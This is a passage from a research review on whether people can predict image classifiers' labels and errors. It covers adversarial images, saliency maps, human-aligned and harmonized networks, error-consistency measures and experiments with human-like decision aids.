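For predicting a model, average agreement is a more useful measure than the share of people above chance. That share is evidence that agreement exists, but it is a poor measure of how strong the agreement is. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on just two of the 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that even blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on half of the images.

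Those two experiments also bear on belief projection. In one, participants tried to guess the machine's label, and in the other, they said what they would call the image themselves. Average agreement was almost identical, at 10.1% and 10.0%, so trying to think like a machine seems to have added nothing to people's own judgment of the image.

### How the options and images change the result

Average agreement still depends heavily on which wrong answers people can choose from. Dujmović and colleagues showed this with ten of the synthetic images and four labels for each. One image contained a bright orange curve, and the network called it a volcano. If the other labels are random, "volcano" may be the only one that suits the curve. In the harder condition, the researchers chose alternatives that also suited it, namely a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Participants agreed with the network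 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were plausible, compared with 25% expected by chance.

People could evidently narrow the network's answer down to a group of labels but not pick out the right one. The network was more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 labels available. Using the network's second choice as the alternative, as Zhou and Firestone did, does not necessarily solve this problem, because when a network is that confident in its first choice, its second need not be the label that people find most tempting.

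The test is deliberately hard with the plausible alternatives, which the researchers picked to compete with the network's label, and easy with random ones. Neither version measures how well people would do with the full list of labels, but the 10% agreement with 48 labels suggests that they would rarely name the right one.

The choice of images matters just as much. In the experiment with 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. It was very high for a few, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like a chain-link fence. Dujmović and colleagues then took several images that the network put in the same category and asked people which looked most and least like it. Agreement was well above chance with the best image from each of ten categories and below chance with the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. When the researchers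 made their own static-like images, people did no better than chance at matching them to the network's labels.

A further experiment used images that fool many networks, with at least nine of ten networks giving each image the same label. People still agreed with the networks less often than expected by chance when the alternative labels were plausible. They agreed with each other more than with the networks, so they were not simply guessing, but they usually saw something different from what the networks responded to.

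Zhou and Firestone accept that people could not decipher some images, such as those with tiny changes to every pixel, and attribute this to the limits of human eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make strange errors when people can easily see what has changed, such as an object's pose or colour. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that tiny changes can influence people too, but a slight influence on perception does not mean that people can name the network's answer.

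Much of this dispute is about whether people and networks see alike, which is a separate question from whether people can predict networks. A blog post, *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019), argues that people can work out why a machine misclassifies an image without processing the image as the machine does. The participants who learned the question-answering model's habits did something similar. They could learn to expect the model to report a pink umbrella in a picture that had no umbrella, without believing that one was there.

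### What practice can teach, compared with maps

Chandrasekaran and colleagues provide the best comparison between practice with feedback and maps, because they tested both on the same model. Feedback improved failure prediction by 13 percentage points and output prediction by 30, while maps made no significant difference. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps for an ordinary classifier raised people's overall prediction accuracy by about six points, but they still described the network as largely unpredictable. Folke and colleagues found a gain of roughly 12 points, but maps helped only on the pictures the network got wrong, which made up about two-thirds of the set.

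However, practice is not always the most effective aid. Grad-CAM maps helped people predict the husky classifier much more than further examples did, and with the foxes, neither helped. Results for the baseball classifier were in between. People improved by four to seven points after the first block with feedback alone, and neighbours added a few more points.

What people can learn from practice therefore seems to depend on how regular the model's behaviour is, as well as how human-like it is. Answering with the dominant colour is an odd way to describe an umbrella, but it is a simple habit that repeatedly produces the same kind of mistake. A model with fewer such habits could be more human-like and more accurate, yet leave people with less to learn from its errors. The question-answering model was crude compared with models from a few years later, so the 30-point gain from practice with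 it is probably a poor guide to what people would learn from practice with a better one.

If so, a human-aligned model should have its greatest advantage among people who have never used it. They have to start from their own answers, which are a better guide to a model that decides as they do. Practice could shrink this advantage if the less human-like model behaved in simple ways, but not if its errors had no pattern that people could learn. None of these experiments gave people practice with two models that differed only in alignment, so they cannot show which case is more common.

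## Experiments that vary how human-like the model is

No published study appears to have tested the alignment claim directly by having people predict the labels of both a human-aligned classifier and an ordinary one. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre call even the broader hypothesis, that human alignment makes vision models more interpretable, "largely untested".

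People did not predict an image classifier's labels in any of the closest experiments. In one, they predicted where a network's features would respond. In two others, they made no predictions, but judged faces with a network's help or rated its saliency maps. The largest prediction experiment used algorithms that rank social media posts.

### Predicting where a network's features respond

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, came closest to a direct test because they compared a network, DINOv2, with an aligned version of itself. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learns from pictures without labels. Other researchers had collected people's judgments of which pictures in a set of three were most alike, then adjusted the network so that its internal representations agreed better with those judgments. The comparison also included DINOv3, a newer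 network whose training encourages features that respond to small areas of a picture.

For each network, the team extracted 7,680 features and trained a simple classifier on them. They then chose the three features that mattered most to the classifier's answer for each of 559 pictures. As in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. The examples were a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, with heat maps showing where it responded in the photographs.

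The score for a click depends on the feature's heat map for the new picture. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the one at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the map's average value. The score is then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot with an average response scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest response scores 1. If a feature responds mainly in one corner, so that 70% of the pixels have below-average responses, a click on a pixel with a stronger response than 85% of the others scores 0.75.

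| Network | Agreement with human similarity judgments | ImageNet accuracy | Median score for locating features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| Aligned DINOv2 | 95.5% | 77% | 86.8% |

After quality checks, the analysis included 119 of 162 participants. They located the aligned network's features significantly better than those of either ordinary network. This is the best evidence so far that making a network more human-like can make some aspect of it easier for people to predict.

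The reason for the improvement is less clear. Alignment also made the features respond in smaller, more distinct areas, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that, across six networks, this property alone had a correlation of 0.91 with how well people located features. Random clicking can't explain the gain, because it scores lower under this formula when a feature responds in a small area. But someone who understood none of the features might still do well by always clicking on the most prominent object, if the aligned features tended to respond there. Colin and colleagues had no group that clicked without first seeing the feature explained, so they could not measure how well this strategy works.

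That omission matters because a similar problem distorted an older task, in which people chose which of two pictures would activate a feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the most informative example pictures with ones that revealed almost nothing. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The ResNet-50 had seemed slightly more interpretable in the original study, but subtracting these baselines reversed the order.

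It is also unclear whether a network needs this kind of alignment to have features that people can locate. An ordinary vision transformer trained on labels scored 86% on the same task, almost as high as the aligned DINOv2, although it agreed with the human similarity judgments slightly less than the original DINOv2 did. Across the six networks compared, the correlation between agreement with these judgments and task score was −0.41, which was not significant. However, all six agreed with people on 83.5% to 87.8% of the judgments, and a correlation over such a narrow range provides little evidence about the effect of training a network to reach 95.5%.

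Even if alignment caused the whole improvement, it might not help people predict labels. A person who knows where each feature responds would still have to know how much it counts towards each label. Alignment also lowered the network's accuracy from 84% to 77%, so someone like Carla, who always forecasts the correct category, would predict the aligned network's labels less often than the original's. The aligned network's errors might be easier to foresee, but nobody tested that.

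Also, the network learned from similarity judgments rather than feature importance maps. Colin and colleagues leave open whether other forms of alignment would have the same effect.

### Help from detectors trained with human guidance

A larger experiment used alignment much closer to harmonization but measured a different outcome. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, studied networks that decide whether a face is real or came from an image generator. Some detectors had learned only from the correct answers, while the human-guided ones had also learned to focus on the regions that people marked as important.

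The main experiment had 1,260 participants. Each judged 18 faces alone and then 18 more with a detector's help, marking the regions that led to each decision. A third of the faces were real, and the rest came from six generators. Participants saw the detector's decision, its saliency map or both, and the detector was either ordinary or human-guided. This made six conditions of about 210 people each.

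Without help, people were correct about 56% of the time. Showing them saliency maps didn't change their accuracy, with or without the detector's decision and regardless of the type of detector. Showing them only the decision raised accuracy to 59%, or 61% if the detector was human-guided. The standard deviation between participants was about 16 points, so the two-point advantage of human guidance was about an eighth of a standard deviation. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance.

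The human-guided detectors were also more accurate, at about 60% compared with 50%, and better advice should help people whatever produced it. A follow-up shows how much this can matter. Boyd and colleagues gave new participants made-up decisions and said that they came from an AI. On the same faces, people's accuracy was:

| Source of the decisions | Accuracy of the decisions | People's accuracy |
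|---|---|---|
| Invented | 10% | 56.6% |
| Ordinary detectors | 50% | 57.5% |
| Human-guided detectors | 60% | 60.4% |
| Invented | 90% | 63.2% |

People's accuracy rose with the accuracy of the decisions, and human guidance does not stand out from this trend.

The result for maps partly avoids this confound, because people who saw only a map did not learn the decision. It suggests that more human-looking maps don't help people much with this task. But the maps may not have been very human-looking. Guidance brought them much closer to people's own markings in average squared difference (0.13 compared with 0.24), but hardly changed their structural similarity to those markings (0.14 compared with 0.13, where 1 means identical).

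None of the participants predicted a detector's decision. Boyd and colleagues reported that people agreed with the decision they saw about 60% of the time for human-guided detectors and 50% for ordinary ones, and they read this as a sign that people recognized the better detectors. On the smaller set of faces used in the follow-up, though, people agreed slightly more with the ordinary detectors (57.3% compared with 55.8%). Agreement with a decision people already know also doesn't show whether they could have predicted it. They may agree because it persuaded them or because they had reached the same answer themselves.

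Adding a map to the decision made people agree with the detector more often but judge the faces less accurately. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that one type of map made people accept more wrong labels for dog images. The map-only condition would have been a prediction task if participants had simply been asked which answer they thought the detector had given.

### Ratings of maps from ordinary and robust networks

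Other researchers have used adversarial training to change how human-like a network's saliency maps look without human data. This method trains the network on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause as many errors as possible. Earlier work found that networks trained this way rely more on shape and have cleaner saliency maps, so they could stand in for human-aligned models.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed such maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one that also blurred its internal activity slightly to reduce noise. Students saw gradient maps from all three networks for 20 small pictures of clothes, animals and vehicles, without knowing which network produced which map. They rated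 their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." At the end, they saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible | Accuracy on clothes | Accuracy on animals and vehicles |
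|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarially trained, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.8% |

Students clearly preferred the maps from adversarially trained networks, but this doesn't mean they could predict those networks better. Their ratings of trust and sufficiency can't be checked against a correct answer, as a forecast can. Trust was highest for networks that were about ten points less accurate on ordinary pictures, which the students didn't know and couldn't have learned from the maps. One student praised the maps of the network with blurring because they matched the object better, but a map can do that without showing when the network will fail.

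Ratings were a poor guide to forecasts in Hase and Bansal's experiment, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports a similar problem with confidence. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's, averaging 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 ranked last of the six networks both in how well people located its features and in how closely their descriptions agreed. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) conclude that whether people can understand a model "can only be measured, not inferred".

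Adversarial training is also a weak substitute for human alignment. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed. The study asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each image. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

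The 67.3% figure is also an estimate of how often belief projection would be right on these images, where guessing would be right half the time. The images were deliberately difficult, so projection should do better on ordinary photographs. The comparison covers only robust classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training improved on ordinary networks.

### Which algorithms people can learn to predict

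The experiment with the most evidence about prediction had nothing to do with pictures. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, start from the observation that people can often predict a system without knowing how it works. They propose that to predict an algorithm, a person has to notice what it responds to, combine this into an idea of what it does, and apply that idea to new cases. Each step requires something of the algorithm:

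- It is *available* if the concept behind it comes to mind easily.
- It is *compact* if a person can think of that concept as one idea, however complicated the computation.
- It is *aligned* if a person who applies the concept reaches the same answers as the algorithm.

According to the theory, people will predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three criteria. The paper gives some examples from image classification. An accurate classifier of cats and dogs should be easy to predict, even if it is a huge neural network. One that separates American crows from common ravens is not available to most people, because they don't know the difference. One that flags ten unrelated breeds of dog is not compact. One that often confuses cats with dogs is not aligned.

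Popowski and colleagues tested the theory on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms that rank political posts from Twitter/X, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants first studied a feed in which six posts that the algorithm ranked very high appeared above six that it ranked very low, and they could add more posts. Nobody told them the algorithm's criteria. They then saw pairs of new posts, one from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They received feedback on ten practice pairs but not on the 30 test pairs.

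Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three criteria and 54% of the time when it did not. Even the least predictable algorithm that met all three reached 79.6%, while the most predictable of the others reached only 61.6%.

The analysis was a logistic regression. If *p* is the probability of a correct prediction and *A*, *C* and *L* are 1 when the algorithm is available, compact and aligned and 0 when it is not, the result is approximately

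$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.07 + 0.04A + 0.18C + 0.39L + 0.17AC - 0.23AL - 0.18CL + 1.83ACL$$

This leaves out differences between individual participants and a very small difference between the two recruitment platforms. Only the last term, which applies when all three criteria hold, was statistically significant. Putting the values for each type of algorithm into the formula gives the accuracy to expect from a typical participant:

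| Criteria met | Example of what the algorithm ranks by | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Number of likes | 89% |
| Available and compact | Number of likes, with random noise | 58% |
| Available and aligned | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | 53% |
| Compact and aligned | Number of first-person pronouns | 58% |
| Available only | The ratio of likes, retweets and views, with noise | 49% |
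| Compact only | Number of first-person pronouns, with noise | 53% |
| Aligned only | A mixture of pronouns, word length and punctuation | 58% |
| None | The same mixture, with noise | 48% |

The coefficient for alignment (0.39) was not significant, but it applies only to algorithms that are neither available nor compact. When people can't work out what an algorithm is doing, it makes little difference whether they would have done it the same way. When an algorithm is both available and compact, alignment raises the implied accuracy from 58% to 89%. The experiment therefore shows that alignment isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't show that alignment is unimportant.

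The way the researchers varied alignment limits what we can conclude about human-like models. Of the four algorithms that were available and compact but not aligned, two had random noise in their rankings, and two used a language model that was only moderately good at recognizing caring or achievement. Nobody can predict random noise, so part of the effect was bound to occur. An ordinary image classifier's odd answers, however, follow patterns that people can sometimes learn.

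Most participants who failed did so because they never found the right concept. People whose description of the algorithm completely matched what it did were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was wrong. Among people whose algorithm met all three criteria, 61% gave a largely or completely correct description, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. Many people assumed the most familiar explanation. When the algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% of participants still thought it used them.

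Participants could also predict an algorithm well with a wrong idea of how it worked, if that idea happened to give the same answers. One participant predicted her algorithm correctly 87% of the time because she believed it favored shorter posts. It used the ratio of likes, retweets and views. About 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with a description that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. People can therefore predict a system without sharing or understanding its strategy, as long as they find something that correlates with its answers.

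The researchers judged which criteria each algorithm met, and only five of the 25 met all three. They registered the study in advance, which limits how far they could fit the categories to the results, but other people might classify some algorithms differently. The pairs also made the task easier than most, because choosing between two posts from opposite ends of a ranking is much simpler than choosing one label out of 1,000.

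### What the theory implies for image classifiers

Popowski and colleagues did not test their examples with pictures, and they recommend trying the theory in other areas before relying on it there. Applying the theory to human-aligned classifiers goes a step further, but it helps explain why "alignment" could matter a great deal in one sense and very little in another.

People who look at a classifier of everyday objects usually know what it is for. The concept "it names the main object" comes to mind at once and is a single idea, so alignment is the only criterion in doubt. Alignment made the largest difference in the experiment under these conditions. However, the theory counts an algorithm as aligned if it gives the answers a person would give, whichever parts of the picture it uses, so this result doesn't directly support the claim that human-aligned feature importance makes models predictable.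 ConvNeXt, for example, is fairly well aligned in this sense because it is usually right, although its saliency maps match people's maps poorly. A harmonized network would be better aligned only to the extent that its *answers* were closer to people's.

Errors are harder to fit into the theory. The researchers point out that predicting errors often requires some knowledge of what happens inside the system, and that they would have to extend the theory to cover this. One way to extend it is to ask whether the errors follow a concept of their own, as the husky classifier's errors did. The rule "snow means wolf" is compact, and it is aligned because the network's concept of snow matches people's. Popowski and colleagues suggest that feature importance explanations work by making concepts more available, and the saliency maps seem to have done this for the snow rule.

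Most people have no concept of how the two species of fox differ, as in the example of the crow and the raven. This would explain why the maps failed, but it is an explanation after the fact. The theory could account for almost any result if researchers chose the categories after learning which classifiers people could predict. The paper suggests ways to measure the criteria independently. For example, researchers could measure availability by showing people some of an algorithm's output and counting how many guess what it uses. They could measure alignment by comparing the algorithm's answers with people's own.

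Matching feature importance maps does not guarantee any of the three criteria, though it could help with availability. People first suspect the features they find most obvious, and harmonization trains a network to rely on the regions people consider important. Someone who guesses that a harmonized network relies on an animal's face is therefore more likely to be right. But this guess identifies only a location, and they need to know which concept the network uses.

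Harmonization has no obvious effect on compactness. Its loss rewards a network for using the regions people use, but not for using them in a way a person could sum up in one idea. A network could rely on dozens of unrelated details of a fox's face and still match the human map closely.

The effect of alignment depends on whether a network that uses the same regions as people also gives the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The harmonized vision transformer became more accurate, so more of its answers matched what people would say. Researchers use a separate measure, error consistency, to study whether human-like feature use also makes a network's remaining errors more like those people make.

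## Comparisons of model errors with human errors

Some researchers give the same pictures to people and to classifiers and compare their mistakes. Participants in these studies rarely predict a model's answers, but the results still bear on the alignment claim because people may project their beliefs onto a model, expecting it to answer as they would. If they do, their predictions are right exactly as often as the model gives the same answer they do. Researchers can therefore use the two sets of answers to calculate how accurate such predictions would have been, without collecting any.

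The calculation doesn't apply to people who have learned how a model tends to behave. In several of these experiments, people saw each picture for only a fraction of a second. Someone with time to study the picture would make fewer mistakes, so fewer could match the model's.

### Error consistency

Two observers who are both right 80% of the time may fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to tell these cases apart. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to measure agreement between raters:

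$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which the two observers are both right or both wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. The formula subtracts $c_{\text{exp}}$ because two very accurate observers agree on most pictures whatever their strategies. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures.

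Suppose a person names 90% of 1,000 pictures correctly, a model names 80% correctly, and κ is 0.3. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The observed agreement is 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.818, so the two are both right or both wrong on 818 pictures. The person makes 100 errors and the model 200. If they share *s* errors, they are both right on 700 + *s* pictures, so 700 + 2*s* = 818 and *s* = 59. The person therefore errs on about 30% of the pictures that the model gets wrong, compared with 10% by chance. The person makes only half as many errors as the model, so they can share at most half of the model's errors, and κ cannot exceed 0.62 at these accuracies.

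| κ | Both right | Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only the person wrong | Outputs predicted by projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 20 | 180 | 80 | 72–74% |
| 0.3 | 759 | 59 | 141 | 41 | 76–82% |
| 0.62 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80–90% |

The last column is a range because κ is calculated only from whether each answer is right. When the person and the model are both wrong, projection predicts the model's output only if they choose the same wrong label. The lower figure assumes they never do, and the upper figure assumes they always do. Raising κ from 0 to 0.3 improves output prediction by 4 to 8 percentage points, although neither the person nor the model becomes more accurate.

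A person can predict a model's output correctly without realizing that the output is wrong. In the earlier example, Ann knew that the animal was a husky and predicted that the network would call it a wolf. Dan also predicted "wolf", but only because he mistook the husky for a wolf himself, so he did not expect an error. A person who projects their own answers onto the model with full confidence never expects it to fail, however human-like its errors are.

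Shared errors are also harder to catch after the model has answered. If a person checks the model's labels against their own, they are sure to notice 180 of its 200 errors when κ is 0, but only 141 when κ is 0.3 and 100 when the overlap is perfect. They will notice a shared error only if the two wrong labels differ. But they also reject fewer correct answers when errors overlap, 41 at a κ of 0.3 compared with 80 at a κ of 0. Whether human-like errors are an advantage therefore depends on whether people want to predict the model's answers or know when to distrust them.

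### Results for early classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet. In the main experiments, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 broad categories, such as car, dog or chair. The experiments used unusual pictures because people and networks were both right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare.

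In the largest experiment, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.066. The networks' errors were also nearly unrelated to people's on line drawings. The networks did better on silhouettes, where the more accurate ones also made more human-like errors.

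The networks were much more consistent with each other. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711, more than twice the κ between two people. Someone who had learned where one of these networks fails would probably have predicted another network better than someone who relied on their own answers.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that making the same errors is necessary for two observers to share a strategy, but not sufficient. For example, two different sorting algorithms return the same list. Such a difference in strategy doesn't matter for projection, which depends only on the answers.

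### Distorted pictures

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared 31 models with people on 14 kinds of altered pictures, such as blurred, noisy or low-contrast ones. Earlier comparisons often pooled mild and severe distortions. Xu and colleagues instead graded each condition by how far it lowered people's accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

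The researchers converted each accuracy, *a*, to log-odds, ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)]. Here $\bar{l}_d$ is the average log-odds for the distorted pictures, and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ and $s_{ud}$ are the average and standard deviation for the undistorted ones. The scores fell into four groups. The researchers left out the most severe group when they ranked the models, because people were only guessing at that severity and had no consistent errors to match.

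People's errors resembled each other's more closely than any model's errors resembled people's. With moderate distortion, the errors of convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 were more human-like than those of vision transformers, although the transformers were typically more accurate on clear pictures. With severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like. Models trained on pictures together with text, such as CLIP, ranked high in both conditions.

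Xu and colleagues also measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both misclassify a picture (*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, 2024). It applies kappa to the observers' labels, using only the pictures both got wrong. Misclassification agreement determines where a person who predicts a model's labels by projecting their own would fall within the ranges in the table above.

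Agreement on which pictures are hard can differ from agreement on the wrong label. At one severe level of low contrast, people agreed strongly on which pictures were too hard but little on what they mistook them for, so projection would fail on most shared errors. Under one of the other distortions, people overlapped less in which pictures they got wrong, but when they did err together they usually chose the same label. Moderate distortion often created what Xu and colleagues call false leads, where a picture suggests the same wrong answer to several people. Some of these also misled the models, so people could have predicted those errors from their own first impression.

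Xu and colleagues write that a model with human-like errors is "more predictable and interpretable in deployment". The harmonization work made the same claim about feature importance, and in both cases nobody tried to forecast what a model would do. The arithmetic of projection supports the claim for outputs but not for failures. The study also had only four participants per condition and did not include the large commercial systems that now answer questions about pictures.

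### Silhouettes and current commercial models

Athreya and Malladi (2026) did include such systems in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They tested 45 models on tasks related to Gestalt grouping, the way people organize separate parts into wholes. For one task, they reused 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 comparison, along with the same ten people's answers. The average κ between two people on these pictures was 0.489, with pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81.

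Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the human level of error consistency. The table shows accuracy and error consistency for a few of the models, and how often each model gave the ten people's most common answer.

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people | Gave people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, an ordinary vision transformer | 76% | 0.22 | 66% |
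| CLIP | 75% | 0.45 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.39 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85% | 0.49 | 87% |

The last column shows how often a forecaster would predict the model correctly by always naming people's most common answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 differ in accuracy by a single picture, so someone like Carla, who always forecasts the correct category, would predict them about equally well. The forecaster who names the most common human answer would predict version 4.6 correctly on eight more pictures than version 4.8, and would do slightly better than Carla on version 4.6.

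The published figures for the same comparison imply that an average of 78% of people were also wrong on the silhouettes that version 4.6 got wrong, compared with 62% for version 4.8. The drawback is that people would find the errors of version 4.6, the more predictable model, harder to notice.

Eighty pictures are too few to rank the models reliably, and a forecaster has only their own answer, not the consensus of ten people. Still, the results update those from 2020, because some models now share people's errors on silhouettes as much as people share each other's. Higher accuracy or a later release does not guarantee this. The results also do not carry over reliably from one task to another, as the correlations between the models' rankings on the study's four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

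### Networks trained to be more human-like

None of these studies reports error consistency for a harmonized network. The closest evidence comes from a speeded recognition experiment in which Fel and colleagues tested whether harmonized networks also *use* the important regions as people do.

The 199 participants decided whether a picture contained an animal. Each greyscale picture showed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as important, and noise covered the rest of the picture. It appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had just over half a second in total to respond. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of important features visible, then did the same for the networks, counting any animal category as "animal". They scaled each curve to the observer's own best performance to compare how quickly additional features led to correct decisions.

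Among ordinary networks, a BagNet with an ImageNet accuracy of only 63% had the most human-like curve, and networks with higher accuracy tended to have less human-like curves. Harmonized networks did not follow this pattern, especially the vision transformer. As more features became visible, its accuracy rose at much the same rate as people's, while the ordinary version needed to see more to reach the same accuracy. The harmonization loss rewards only a match between feature importance maps, so it did not directly train this similarity.

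However, the experiment revealed only the regions that people consider important. A network trained to rely on those regions loses less of the information it uses when the background is hidden. The human-like curve could therefore reflect which regions the network uses and not how it uses them. Fel and colleagues have some evidence against this reading. The attention maps (not the gradient maps) of the ordinary and harmonized transformers matched ClickMe maps about equally well, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.38. They conclude that harmonization changed how the network combines information more than what it attends to.

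In either case, the curves are averages and do not show which pictures an observer got wrong. If a person and a network are both right on 70% of the pictures at some level of visibility, κ could be anywhere from −0.43, if they share no errors, to 1, if they share all of them. The experiment therefore shows that harmonized networks become accurate at a human-like rate as more features appear, but not whether they make human-like errors, which projection requires. Comparing the same responses picture by picture could settle this.

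A different kind of training has made models' answers more like people's. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They used it to label a large number of new triplets, then adjusted other networks to match those labels. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority's choice on 36% to 57% of triplets. The adjusted networks matched it on 66% to 69%, slightly above the rate at which people agreed with each other.

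On triplets where an adjusted network and an unaligned one gave different answers, every participant agreed more often with the adjusted one. Participants who assumed a network would answer as they did would therefore have predicted the adjusted one better. But the task was to pick the odd one out rather than name an object, and the training used similarity judgments rather than feature importance maps. Human-likeness on one of these measures is weak evidence of human-likeness on another. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) found that, across 42 models, similar measures tended to agree, but odd-one-out judgments were an exception.

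The adjusted networks were up to 9.5 percentage points more accurate at naming objects in natural adversarial images. In the experiment by Folke and colleagues, participants who saw no explanations predicted only about a quarter of a network's answers on such images. This kind of training therefore removes some of the errors that people find hardest to predict, though the remaining errors may or may not become more like human errors.

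### An experiment that varied only the errors

Real models differ in many ways besides their errors, so Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, used invented advice. They first asked 305 people to judge whether faces looked older than 21, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again. They then constructed equally accurate decision aids that made different errors. Human-like aids erred on the cases most people got wrong, anti-human-like aids on the cases most people got right, and random aids erred at random.

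Another 596 people answered 50 questions each. For every question they gave their own answer, saw the aid's answer and then decided whether to change theirs. The initial answers show how well projection would have worked:

| Errors of the aid | Participant's first answer matched the aid's | Rated predictability (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 74% | 0.57 |
| Random | 56% | 0.23 |
| Anti-human-like | 43% | 0.01 |

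This is the clearest demonstration that where a model makes errors can matter for projection when accuracy is equal. For the anti-human-like aid, people would have been right more often by predicting the opposite of their own answer than by predicting their own answer. Participants rated the human-like aids as easier to predict, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested whether they could actually predict them.

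The differences are much larger than real classifiers would produce. The researchers made the aids as human-like or as unlike people as they could. There were only two possible answers, so whenever a person and an aid were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. On two of the tasks, people were right only about 60% of the time, so an aid could share many of their errors. People make few errors on pictures of everyday objects, so which pictures a model gets wrong has less effect on how often its answers match theirs.

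Participants judged the human-like aids to be about 6 percentage points more accurate than the anti-human-like ones, although the two were equally accurate. Failing to notice errors they shared with the aids could explain this, but participants learned the right answers during the first half of the experiment, so it is probably not the whole explanation. Participants may also have forgiven mistakes they could imagine making themselves.

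Human-like aids were also more persuasive when they were wrong. When participants had the right answer and the aid disagreed, they switched to the wrong answer about 34% of the time with a human-like aid and 12% with an anti-human-like one. The comparison is not quite fair, because human-like aids err on hard questions, where even people who answer correctly are likely to be unsure. But a human-like model would also fail on hard questions in practice. Participants' final answers were slightly more accurate with the anti-human-like aids, whose mistakes were easier to reject.

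### Whether doubt can reveal a shared error

Dan could still foresee the network's failure if he was unsure what the animal was. He might think it looks like a wolf, but suspect that the network may get it wrong because he has doubts himself. Human-like errors would then also help people predict failures, as long as people feel unsure about the pictures that the model gets wrong.

Some of the silhouette results support this. Athreya and Malladi show that κ can be rewritten as

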